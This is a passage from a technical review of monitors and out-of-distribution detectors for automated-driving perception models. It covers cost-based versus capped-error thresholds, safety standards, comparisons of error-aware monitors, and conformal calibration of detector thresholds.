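The rule that weighs M against F ranks detections in the same order, because p is low where this ratio is high. It cancels a detection if the ratio exceeds M/F times the number of correct detections per false one. In the example, with M at three times F, that threshold is 3 × 95/198, or 1.44. The two approaches therefore differ only in where they stop cancelling detections, and every cap implies a value of M/F. If one more miss at the 5% limit would remove two more false alarms, the team has in effect treated a miss as being as bad as two false alarms, perhaps without noticing.

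In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) illustrate such requirements for driving. They took networks that label every pixel of a street scene and rejected pixels that were too far from the training data in Mahalanobis distance. They required at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage, the share of pixels that keep a label. These numbers were assumed for illustration, and the paper notes that a full perception system would need stricter ones. The risk measure gives missing and wrongly added pixels equal weight, so a safety team would have to defend treating the two errors as equally serious.

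Capping one error rate can leave the other very high. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) capped one error rate at 25% on data about criminal reoffending, and the other was well above 25%. If the two classes overlap enough, no rule can keep both error rates within their limits while deciding every case. Rava and Gang therefore let the classifier leave some cases undecided. They choose two thresholds so that, with high probability, both error rates among the decided cases stay within their limits. A car still has to act in the undecided cases, so the fallback's errors add to the classifier's.

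A cost calculation has the opposite weakness, since it can favor a design that is unacceptable in absolute terms. With M at three times F, the example's veto clearly has the lowest cost of the three basic designs, yet it misses almost 10% of hazards. A 5% limit on misses would rule out that veto and any other that cancels even one correct detection, because the primary model alone misses 5%.

Weighting errors by their harm is most useful for comparing designs whose errors do similar kinds of harm, when the team knows how common hazards are. Caps on error rates suit cases where a regulator or customer has set a limit, or where the frequency of hazards is unknown, since the miss rate per hazard doesn't depend on that frequency. A cap that looks strict can still allow many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a car with 10,000 hazard-free encounters a year would make 10 needless emergency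 stops.

### From Chow's rule to unfamiliar inputs

Both approaches appear in early work on classifiers that may decline to answer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read badly printed characters, using two criteria. The first minimised the expected loss from decisions, and the second minimised errors at a fixed rejection rate. The first led to what is now called Chow's rule, which rejects an input if the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from rejecting. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the machine should reject any character it reads with less than 80% confidence. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that capping the error rate or the rejection rate leads to the same kind of rule, with a different threshold.

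In Chow's rule, a rejection costs the same whatever the character was, perhaps because a clerk reads it instead. A veto is different, since cancelling a detection costs nothing if the object is a traffic cone and M if it is a person. Slowing down is a closer match. Suppose it costs a fixed amount R and gives the system time to decide correctly. Slowing is then the cheapest option for

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

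Suppose missing a hazard is three times as bad as braking hard for a false alarm, and slowing down is 0.3 times as bad. The car should then ignore a detection if the probability of a real hazard is below 10%, slow down if it is between 10% and 70%, and brake hard if it is higher. If slowing down is instead more than 0.75 times as bad as braking hard for a false alarm, it is never the best choice.

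These rules need accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Unfamiliar input makes the probabilities especially unreliable. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for familiar inputs that are hard to classify, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived a rule that covers both. Let e be the expected cost of the classifier's answer if the input is familiar, u the share of unfamiliar inputs in operation, and g the ratio of the input's probability density among unfamiliar inputs to its density among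 familiar ones. Answering an unfamiliar input costs U, rejecting it costs V, and rejecting a familiar input costs R. Comparing the expected costs of answering and rejecting gives

reject if e + (U − V) × [u/(1 − u)] × g > R

Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer or for any answer to an unfamiliar input, R is 0.2, V is 0, and one input in a thousand is unfamiliar. A 99% confident answer has e = 0.01, so the system should reject it only if g exceeds about 190. At 85% confidence, the threshold falls to about 50. If one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, the threshold for the 99% confident answer is only about 19. A detector that uses only e or only g can't weigh one against the other.

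Confidence alone can fail completely to show whether an input belongs to an unknown class. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an input is equally likely to belong to each known class, and the confidence is the same whether the chance of an unknown class is 1% or 90%.

In practice, g is hard to estimate because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that no algorithm can reliably learn the best rule from familiar data alone without further assumptions. Their method adds unlabelled inputs, which engineers could record while the system operates. Heng and Soh compare inputs that the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong, rather than familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. This suits an override well,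 since its flag rates also depend on the model's errors, but it requires examples of those errors.

Franc and colleagues assume that the loss from answering an unfamiliar input, U, is greater than the loss from rejecting it, V. A veto can violate this assumption. Suppose a share k of the unfamiliar objects that the model reports as pedestrians really are people. The average loss is (1 − k)F from braking for such an object and kM from cancelling the detection, so U exceeds V only if k < F/(F + M). If M is three times F, unfamiliarity is a reason to cancel a detection only if fewer than a quarter of these objects are people. If the unfamiliar objects are mostly children and wheelchair users, the detector's flags are a reason to brake.

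### Where the costs come from

Car makers use a hazard analysis to estimate the factors that go into M and F. Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3). Exposure (E0 to E4) rates how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous, and controllability (C0 to C3) rates how hard it is for the driver or others to prevent the harm. Together the ratings determine how rigorous the development must be, from ordinary quality management up to integrity level D.

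These levels are ranks, so their ratio doesn't give M/F, but we can estimate it from the same three factors. Suppose one false alarm in five happens with another car close behind, and one in twenty of those following drivers fails to stop. One false alarm in a hundred then causes a rear-end collision. Suppose also that hitting a pedestrian does ten times as much harm as a rear-end collision. If a distracted driver fails to brake after half of the system's misses, a miss does as much harm on average as 0.5 × 10/0.01 = 500 false alarms, and the alarm is the better choice. If an attentive driver fails to brake after only one miss in fifty, the ratio is 20 and the veto is better. The choice can therefore depend on the driver's attention alone, which helps to explain why SMIRK's hazard analysis, for a car with a responsible driver, could favour a veto.

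ISO 26262 doesn't cover cases where a perception model overlooks a pedestrian while every component works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, addresses risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include specification gaps and performance limits. Missing a pedestrian and braking for a plastic bag can both qualify. The standard provides a framework for arguing that the remaining risk is reasonable, but manufacturers must justify what rates of these errors are acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components and covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by their insufficient outputs.

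In practice, the standards lead towards caps on missed hazards. Hodge and colleagues describe the usual route, in which engineers work out how a component could contribute to each system hazard, derive safety requirements for it, and argue in a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) that the component meets them. For a monitored model, the team has to divide a system-level limit on misses between the primary model and the detector.

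The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remain current in December 2026, but ISO is revising both. Part 8 of the third edition of ISO 26262 is already a draft international standard, and ISO began a working-draft study for the second edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine-learning applications in aviation in March 2024 and a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. In the 2024 guidance, EASA expects applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution, and to indicate deviations to users. The effect of an indication on missed hazards and false alarms depends on how the crew responds, because it neither overrides the perception model nor raises an alarm.

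### Disputes about the costs

A false alarm can cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes hard, and false alarms can also make drivers stop using the system. Some engineers still regard them as only a nuisance, since most end with a startled driver and no damage. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, mention both safety risks and lost trust as possible results of a classifier's failures, although they measure neither.

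A small loss of trust can cancel an alarm's benefit. The example's alarm catches 97 of 100 hazards instead of 95. If its extra false alarms led just over 2% of drivers to switch the system off, the fleet would catch fewer hazards than without the alarm. A veto catches only about 90, but it could still reduce misses across the fleet if the unaided model's false alarms would make more than 5% of drivers switch the system off and the veto prevented this. A veto can never reduce misses in a single car with the system on. False alarms therefore affect safety even on roads where rear-end collisions are rare. The size of the effect depends on how many drivers switch the system off, which a designer has to find out for each system.

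People also disagree about whether deaths and inconvenience belong on one scale. Franc, Prusa and Voracek observe that losses are hard to set when they come in different physical units. A moral objection is that, on a single scale, enough inconvenience can outweigh a death. But any threshold still trades misses for false alarms at some rate, even if nobody states it. A reasonable compromise is to count only injuries in M and F and to cap needless stops separately. A very tight cap can still lead to deaths, so the team should calculate how many additional misses it causes.

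Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. Pedestrians suffer most of the harm from misses, while the car's occupants and the drivers behind them suffer from false alarms, and only the buyer chooses the car. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 300 false alarms, but buyers give a stranger's injury a tenth of its weight. A manufacturer who designs for buyers will use a ratio of 30 and fit the veto, although the alarm would do less harm overall. A cap on misses protects pedestrians from this, but a cap on the average miss rate may not protect them all equally. If 90% of pedestrians are adults and the rest are children, a system that misses 4% of the adults and 14% of the children still meets a 5% limit. Rava and Gang make the same point about pooled error rates, which can be low even when the rate is high for a class that contributes few cases. A team that wants to protect children has to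 set a separate limit for them and collect enough test encounters with children to check it.

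## Choosing a detector whose score tracks the model's errors

An override works best when the detector's flags are concentrated on the primary model's errors, but an OOD detector looks for unfamiliar input instead. Models often handle unfamiliar input correctly, and they make mistakes on familiar input. Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would therefore make both kinds of error:

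| | Primary model right | Primary model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Accepts, correctly | Accepts: missed error |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Flags: needless flag | Flags, correctly |

A real detector also misjudges what is familiar, so it raises some needless flags on familiar inputs and misses some errors on unfamiliar ones.

An out-of-distribution detector can miss a model's error on an ordinary image. If the model overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat on a clear day, the image may resemble the training data so closely that the detector raises no alarm.

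### Scoring monitors on the model's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it gives the true answer Ω(x):

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An *out-of-model-scope* input is one that the model gets wrong, and an ideal monitor rejects exactly those inputs. Each model has its own scope, which changes when engineers retrain the model. In the usual OOD test, by contrast, whether the detector should reject an image depends only on which dataset the image came from.

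"Unfamiliar" also has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, in three steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Somebody has to decide which step counts as out-of-distribution. If they choose the first, a perfect OOD detector rejects every image at that step, although the network classifies four out of five correctly.

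In their main experiments, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three familiar datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. With two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, this gave 54 scenarios.

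They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the dataset labels as flags. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, it raised no needless flags, because a classifier can't be right about a class it doesn't have. This doesn't carry over to braking, where a pedestrian detector can correctly ignore a garden gnome it has never seen, which makes a flag needless. The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the 18 scenarios, all of them on familiar images. On altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share and flagged many images that the network had classified correctly.

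These tests contain a far higher proportion of unfamiliar images than a car would encounter on the road. Suppose one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, and the model gets all of those wrong along with 6.3% of the familiar ones, which is the CIFAR-10 network's error rate. Out of 100,000 images, a perfect OOD detector would catch 100 errors and miss about 6,300.

Guérin and colleagues next compared six real monitors. One used the Mahalanobis distance, one used softmax confidence, and one used the energy score, another summary of the raw class scores. Two more used ReAct to clip unusually high activations before computing the confidence or the energy. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, records each feature's range over the training images of a class and flags any image whose features fall outside those ranges.

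Guérin and colleagues got different results when they scored the monitors on the network's errors instead of on OOD labels. Outside-the-Box caught clearly the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead in catching unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see in the error-based scores. A team that chooses a monitor from an OOD leaderboard may therefore choose the wrong one.

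Guérin and colleagues also improved the Outside-the-Box monitor by leaving out the training images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a feature lies between 0.2 and 0.5 for every cat that the network classifies correctly, but has a value of 2.0 for one misclassified cat. Including that cat stretches the range to 2.0, and the monitor then accepts many strange images. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these were often outliers. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of flagged images that were errors stayed at about 68%. The gain is small but very consistent across the 54 scenarios, and it takes almost no extra effort. They tested the change only on Outside-the-Box.

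### Later criticism and a defence

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that popular methods couldn't reliably recognise unfamiliar input even if unfamiliarity were a good guide to errors, because they use the features or confidence of a classifier that has learned only to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

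Confidence has a different weakness. A classifier can be unsure how to label a photograph that shows several objects, even if all of them are familiar. It can also label an unfamiliar object confidently, as when one model labelled a giraffe as a horse. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, detectors based on confidence accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

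Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no detector has in operation, to find the limit for any method based on features. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95% on their hardest comparison.

Another remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that classifies keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers for the extra class. It handled bottles and cans well but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. They think it is unrealistic to expect representative examples for driving, where the unfamiliar objects are different each time. Training a model to be unsure about outliers also reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes,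 which for a car could mean more errors in fog.

Li and colleagues advise designers to decide whether they want a model that works despite a change or one that flags it. They still consider OOD detection a legitimate aim and ask for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Guérin and colleagues' objection would apply even to a method that estimated this probability perfectly.

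The difficulty of finding representative examples also supports the best argument for keeping OOD detectors. Labeling an error requires the input, the true answer and the model's output, so nobody can label errors in situations that haven't been recorded. For this reason, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call the model scope "purely theoretical" in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and use an OOD monitor alongside one aimed at the model's errors. Three of the four critics from 2022, including Guérin, also worked on this paper.

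Dario and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images of landing approaches. Their OOD monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and flags any image with an extreme value in one of them. Their error monitor draws boxes around the inner features of the network's correct training detections, much as Outside-the-Box does. Here are some of the results, as percentages of all images in each test:

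| Test images | Network wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: needless flags | Box monitor: errors caught | Box monitor: needless flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Medium noise | 60.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 3.7 | 14.6 |

On ordinary images, about 21% of the OOD monitor's flags fell on errors, compared with 20% for random flagging and 38% for the box monitor. In noise, the OOD monitor caught every error, but only because it flagged every image. Dario and colleagues accept such high rejection rates because they expect these conditions to be rare. That is reasonable when a faulty camera makes the network wrong 60% of the time, but harder to accept in fog, where the network was still right on about three quarters of the images.

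The two monitors caught partly different errors. Together with a third, which checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain, they caught about half of the network's errors on ordinary images but needlessly flagged 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The defence of OOD detectors therefore holds for large changes, such as sensor noise, that make earlier measurements of the network's errors obsolete. An OOD detector can detect that the system has left the conditions in which engineers tested it. Within those conditions, a monitor designed to detect the model's errors is the better choice.

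### Checking boxes to remove false detections

A classifier gives one answer per image, which a monitor can accept or reject. An object detector can be right about some objects in an image, wrong about others and silent about the rest. Because a missed pedestrian leaves no box to score, a monitor that scores boxes can only cancel detections, so it suits a veto. (If the model labels a person as some harmless object, a flag on that box could trigger an alarm, but this doesn't help when the model reports nothing.)

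In *BAM*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) built such a monitor for Faster R-CNN, a common object detector. They ran the model on its training images and collected the 1,024 features behind each confident detection. Within each class, they grouped similar detections into clusters and recorded each feature's minimum and maximum in every cluster. These ranges define a "box" in feature space, which is different from the rectangle drawn around an object in an image. The researchers then enlarged the boxes until 95% of familiar objects fell inside one. The monitor cancels a detection if its features lie outside every box for the predicted class.

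Using many boxes lets the monitor follow irregular shapes. For example, the features of pedestrians may form several separate clusters, and the space between these clusters may contain features that no pedestrian produces. VOS, which Wu and colleagues used for comparison, assumes one bell-shaped cluster per class.

The box monitor and VOS were both tested on photographs of unknown objects, where every detection of a known class is false. For a model trained on KITTI, a German driving dataset, the box monitor accepted 2% to 5% of these false detections, depending on the source of the photographs, and VOS accepted 8% to 19%. For a model trained on BDD100K, a larger and more varied American driving dataset, the box monitor accepted 31% to 48% and VOS 42% to 54%. These figures are for one of the three versions of the model. Across all three versions, the box monitor did better in 16 of 18 comparisons.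 The extra computing time was 0.3 milliseconds per detection on KITTI and 9 milliseconds per image in a demanding case on BDD100K.

A veto at this threshold would cancel about 5% of the detections of familiar objects. The share of false alarms it would remove on a road is less certain, because the unfamiliar photographs came from general collections, not from driving, and contained only unknown objects. On a road, a model can also mistake a familiar shadow or lamp post for a pedestrian. Wu and colleagues built their boxes from all confident detections in training, right or wrong, so a repeated mistake could end up inside a box. Dario and colleagues avoided this by using only correct detections.

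### Predicting missed objects from the whole image

A monitor for missed objects has to judge the whole image. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train one to recognise images in which an object detector, YOLOv8, has overlooked a person. It compares the detector's inner features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels:

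1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the monitor collects its features at three resolutions, which suit small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO condenses the same image into 768 numbers.
3. A fusion network combines the three sets of YOLOv8 features and relates them to the DINO numbers through attention, a learned weighting of the information.
4. Two small networks convert the fused features and the DINO numbers into vectors u and v, with 64 numbers each.
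5. The score is the cosine of the angle between these vectors, u·v / (|u||v|). The monitor accepts the image if the score is above 0.843 and otherwise rejects it.

For training, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and safe otherwise. Training adjusts the fusion network and the two small networks so that u and v point in similar directions for safe images and different directions for unsafe ones. YOLOv8 and DINO stay unchanged. They chose the threshold that rejected 5% of the safe images in a separate validation set, which is the 5% false-positive rate.

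On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all test images and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The second figure is higher because the monitor sets aside images in which YOLOv8 did badly, not because it helps YOLOv8 find more people.

Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share of images the detector rejected, and the 5% figure covers only the safe ones. Their results do imply that at least 24% of the people were in rejected images. Even if every person that YOLOv8 found was in an accepted image, the accepted images could hold at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of all the people. If YOLOv8 found half of the people in the rejected images, those images would hold 59% of all the people. The consequences of so many rejections depend on the fallback, which can't be hard braking for every crowded pavement.

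The test also leaves out cases where the model correctly detects no one, and an alarm's performance depends heavily on how often it flags those cases. All 2,693 test images contain at least one person, so the results don't show how often the monitor would reject an empty road.

Three OOD methods fitted to the safe training images hardly helped: the share of people found in accepted images was 65.1% to 65.5%, compared with 64.3% without a monitor. The comparison is uneven, though, because these methods didn't have the error labels. A network that had the labels but used only the DINO features reached 69.1%. When Zimmermann and colleagues kept both sets of features but replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier, they got 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining error labels with the detector's own features, and little from the angle.

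The advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, craft objects, tattoos and bad weather, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of people on average with no monitor and 34.2% in the images the new monitor accepted. A method based on the distance to the nearest training images reached 32.8%, and did better than the new monitor on sketches and craft objects. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the monitor reaches 85% on new kinds of image too, but their own results contradict this, since YOLOv8 found only 19.3% of the people in the cartoons the monitor accepted. Error labels evidently help most on images like the labelled ones, as the defenders of OOD detection would expect.

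Monitors for missed objects have had mixed results on driving data. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trained a monitor on features from several layers of an object detector. It separated images with missed objects from the rest with an AUROC of 84% to 91% on KITTI and 72% to 80% on BDD100K, depending on the detector. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) worked with lidar and looked for missed road users in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car. Its best monitor had an AUROC of 70.4%. To catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, that monitor had to flag 75.9% of the frames without one.

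Even when the monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues caught only half of the frames with a missed object, it flagged 23.9% of the frames without one. At those rates, an alarm in the 10,000-encounter example would prevent 2.5 misses and add about 2,300 false alarms. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor to supplement other evidence, not as an alarm on its own.

Another score tested was the detector's highest confidence in each frame, with low confidence treated as a warning. It did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 43.6%, probably because crowded frames contain more objects to miss and also more that are easy to detect.

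### Choosing and testing a detector

The team should first collect the errors that the override must fix. For a veto, these are the model's false detections, and for an alarm, the hazards it missed. The team then has to define which of these errors count. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a missed car is hazardous only inside a region of interest. The system's tracker drops a car only after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more then lead to a crash. A monitor that flagged every missed detection in this system would mostly flag harmless ones.

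The next step is to find a signal that carries information about those errors:

| Error to fix | Promising signal | Signal unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|
| False detection of an unknown object | Features of the predicted box | Brightness and other properties of the whole image |
| Missed object that the sensor recorded | Features of the whole image, in a monitor trained on the model's misses | Scores of the boxes that the model did report |
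| Errors caused by noise or a failing camera | Simple image properties, compared with the training images | Box features alone, which caught few such errors in the runway test |
| Object hidden from the sensor | A second sensor with a different view | Any score computed from the first sensor's data |

A monitor trained on a model's errors needs examples that resemble the errors the model makes in operation. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2022 study misclassified 0.25% of its training images but 6.3% of its test images, so the training images supplied few errors for a monitor to learn from. Keser and Knoll dealt with this by dividing their data into three parts. They trained the object detector on the first part and froze it, ran it on the second to collect misses for training the monitor, and tested the monitor on the third, which they had used to train neither model. Near-duplicate images must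 stay in the same part, so Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway together. A car maker could do the same with all frames from one drive.

The test should use the finished primary model. For a veto, it should measure how often the detector flags correct detections (a) and false ones (b). For an alarm, it should measure how often the detector flags missed hazards (c) and cases where the model correctly reports no hazard (d). Unless a is well below b for a veto, or d is well below c for an alarm, the detector does little better than random flagging, whatever its AUROC on an OOD benchmark.

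Detectors should be compared at the same false alarm rate. In one of Keser and Knoll's tests, their monitor had the highest AUROC, 91.2%, but at the threshold they used it failed to flag 21% of the images with missed objects. A simpler monitor with an AUROC of 89.1% failed to flag only 6% at its own threshold. Someone should also check the apparent false alarms, because the labels may be wrong. Keser and Knoll found some in images where the labellers had left out a distant vehicle or a bicycle.

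None of this covers situations missing from the data, but a team can imitate them by removing every image with fog, or every image with children, from the data used to build the detector. It can then measure the same rates on the removed images. If a monitor trained on errors does much worse on those images, the team can add an OOD detector for that kind of change and measure how many needless flags it adds.

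## Setting the threshold and combining successive frames

A detector's threshold determines which scores lead to an override. A team that knows how common hazards are and how harmful each error is can derive the threshold from those figures. Otherwise it can cap one error and find the threshold from data:

1. Freeze the primary model and the detector. Take recordings that played no part in training either of them, and divide these by whole drives into a calibration set and a test set.
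2. Run both components on the calibration set, and record each score with the model's output and the true answer.
3. Choose the error to cap, and keep only the inputs on which it can occur.
4. Sort the scores and read off the threshold that keeps the error under the cap.
5. Measure the error on the test set, separately for each condition and type of object as well as overall.

The inputs to keep in step 3 depend on the override. To cap the misses that a veto adds, the team needs correct detections. To cap the false alarms that an alarm adds, it needs encounters in which the model rightly reported nothing. To cap the share of the model's missed hazards that an alarm also fails to catch, it needs examples of those hazards.

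Step 5 is needed because the overall false-alarm rate can be low even when the rate in one condition is high. Suppose 90% of correct detections happen in daylight, where the detector flags 0.2% of them, and 10% happen at dusk, where it flags 8.2%. The overall rate is 1%, but a veto would cancel about one in twelve correct detections at dusk. If the car can detect dusk, the team can set a separate threshold for it using calibration data recorded in that condition.

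### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a version of step 4 that comes with a guarantee. It turns a score into a p-value by counting how many calibration scores are at least as high. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives the usual formula for n calibration inputs:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the input if p is no greater than the cap, α.

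Suppose a team wants to flag at most 20% of correct detections and has calibration scores from nine of them: 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.5. A new detection that scores 3.0 has one calibration score above it, so p is 2/10 and the detector flags it. A detection that scores 2.5 has two above it, so p is 3/10 and the detector accepts it. The threshold is 2.7, the second-highest score. With nine calibration scores, p can't fall below 1/10, so under a 5% cap the detector would never flag anything. A 5% cap needs at least 19 scores, and a 1% cap needs at least 99.

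The guarantee requires the new detection to be *exchangeable* with the calibration data, meaning that every ordering of the ten detections is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it has a 20% chance of being in the top two. This argument works for any score, even a poor one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the general result that, for an input from the same distribution as the calibration data, the probability of a flag is at most α.

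That probability is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. With 999 correct detections and a 1% cap, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, but the true flag rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%, depending on which detections are in the set. A team that wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% should use the fifth-highest score instead.

Conformal calibration doesn't guarantee how many unseen hazards the detector will catch. A detector that output random numbers would meet a 1% cap and catch 1% of the hazards that the model missed. The cap also doesn't limit the share of flags that are needless. *Beyond Validity* (2026) calls the share that fall on ordinary inputs the false discovery proportion. Under a 1% cap, the alarm in the 10,000-encounter example would raise 97 needless flags and catch 2 hazards.

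Exchangeability fails when the weather, the camera or the city changes. It also fails if a team shuffles video frames before dividing them, because near-copies of training images then get low calibration scores and the threshold ends up too low for a new drive. Dividing the data by drive avoids this, but the effective sample size is then the number of drives, however many frames they contain. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) similarly examines whether a calibration set contains enough types of object to support a threshold for a new type. By the ranking argument, a team would need at least 19 types to ensure that a new one has at most a 5% chance of producing any score above the threshold.

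Another approach, *adaptive* conformal prediction, adjusts the calibration while the system runs. *Safety Monitoring for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) combines it with continued training and reports guarantees in cases where other ways of estimating uncertainty gave none. However, the adjustment depends on feedback about recent errors, which a car may never receive after missing a pedestrian.

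### Capping missed hazards instead

Risk control extends the same reasoning to other errors, including missed hazards. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied it to monitors for language models, but it works with any score. For an alarm, the team collects n hazards that the primary model missed and counts how many of them, m, the detector would accept at each threshold. It then picks the highest threshold for which

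(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

With 99 such hazards and a 5% cap, the detector may accept at most 4, and the cap again holds only on average. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, it may accept at most 1 of the 99. With fewer than 59 examples, even accepting none would not give that confidence. The cap also applies only to hazards like those collected, so if they are all adults at dusk, it doesn't cover children.

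A cap on misses can also cause many false alarms, because the threshold has to fall until the detector flags enough hazards to meet the cap. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on language models solving mathematics problems, where a miss is a wrong solution that the monitor accepts. The miss rate stayed within its cap, but when the cap was low, the monitor flagged many correct solutions.

A better score lets the monitor catch more errors at the same false-alarm rate. When the monitor was allowed to flag about 30% of correct solutions, it caught over 90% of wrong ones using a separately trained checking model, but only about half using the language model's own confidence. Calibration can't improve a weak score and only lets the team choose between more misses and more needless flags.

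### Risk-coverage curves

A team can compare thresholds before choosing one by plotting a risk-coverage curve, which shows the share of outputs the detector accepts (coverage) against the error rate among them (risk). Henriksson and colleagues drew such curves for their street-scene networks, with example limits of 15% risk and 50% coverage. For each image, they tried 60 thresholds, from the smallest Mahalanobis distance in the image to the largest. At each threshold, they discarded the pixels beyond it and calculated the risk of the rest as 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true regions. They then averaged the results over each dataset.

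The three networks had learned from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities. The table shows how much of the image each network could label at 15% risk:

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other cities | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 validation set (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
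| BDD100K (United States) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

On Cityscapes the detector had to reject only 1% to 2% of the pixels to bring the networks' risk down from between 18% and 20% to 15%. On BDD100K no network came close to meeting the risk limit, and even the best one would have needed a limit of 28.6% to keep half of the pixels. Distance from the training cities doesn't explain all of this, since A2D2 is also German. A2D2's labels divide some classes more finely, and the BDD100K cameras don't always face forwards. Some of the measured risk may therefore come from mismatched labels, not from errors that would matter on a road.

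The curves are also optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues chose the range of thresholds separately for each image. They note that this is infeasible during operation, when a car has to use a threshold fixed in advance. On several datasets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk on the pixels it accepted, because the detector discarded correct pixels before wrong ones.

### Why every model update needs a new threshold

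A threshold that suits one version of a model can be wrong for the next, even if the two versions are equally accurate. Henriksson and colleagues tested three detectors on four image classifiers. The detectors generally improved as the classifiers did, but with a lot of variation. Among saved versions of the classifiers whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, the detectors' AUROC varied by as much as 10% on one set of unfamiliar photographs and 20% on pictures of house numbers.

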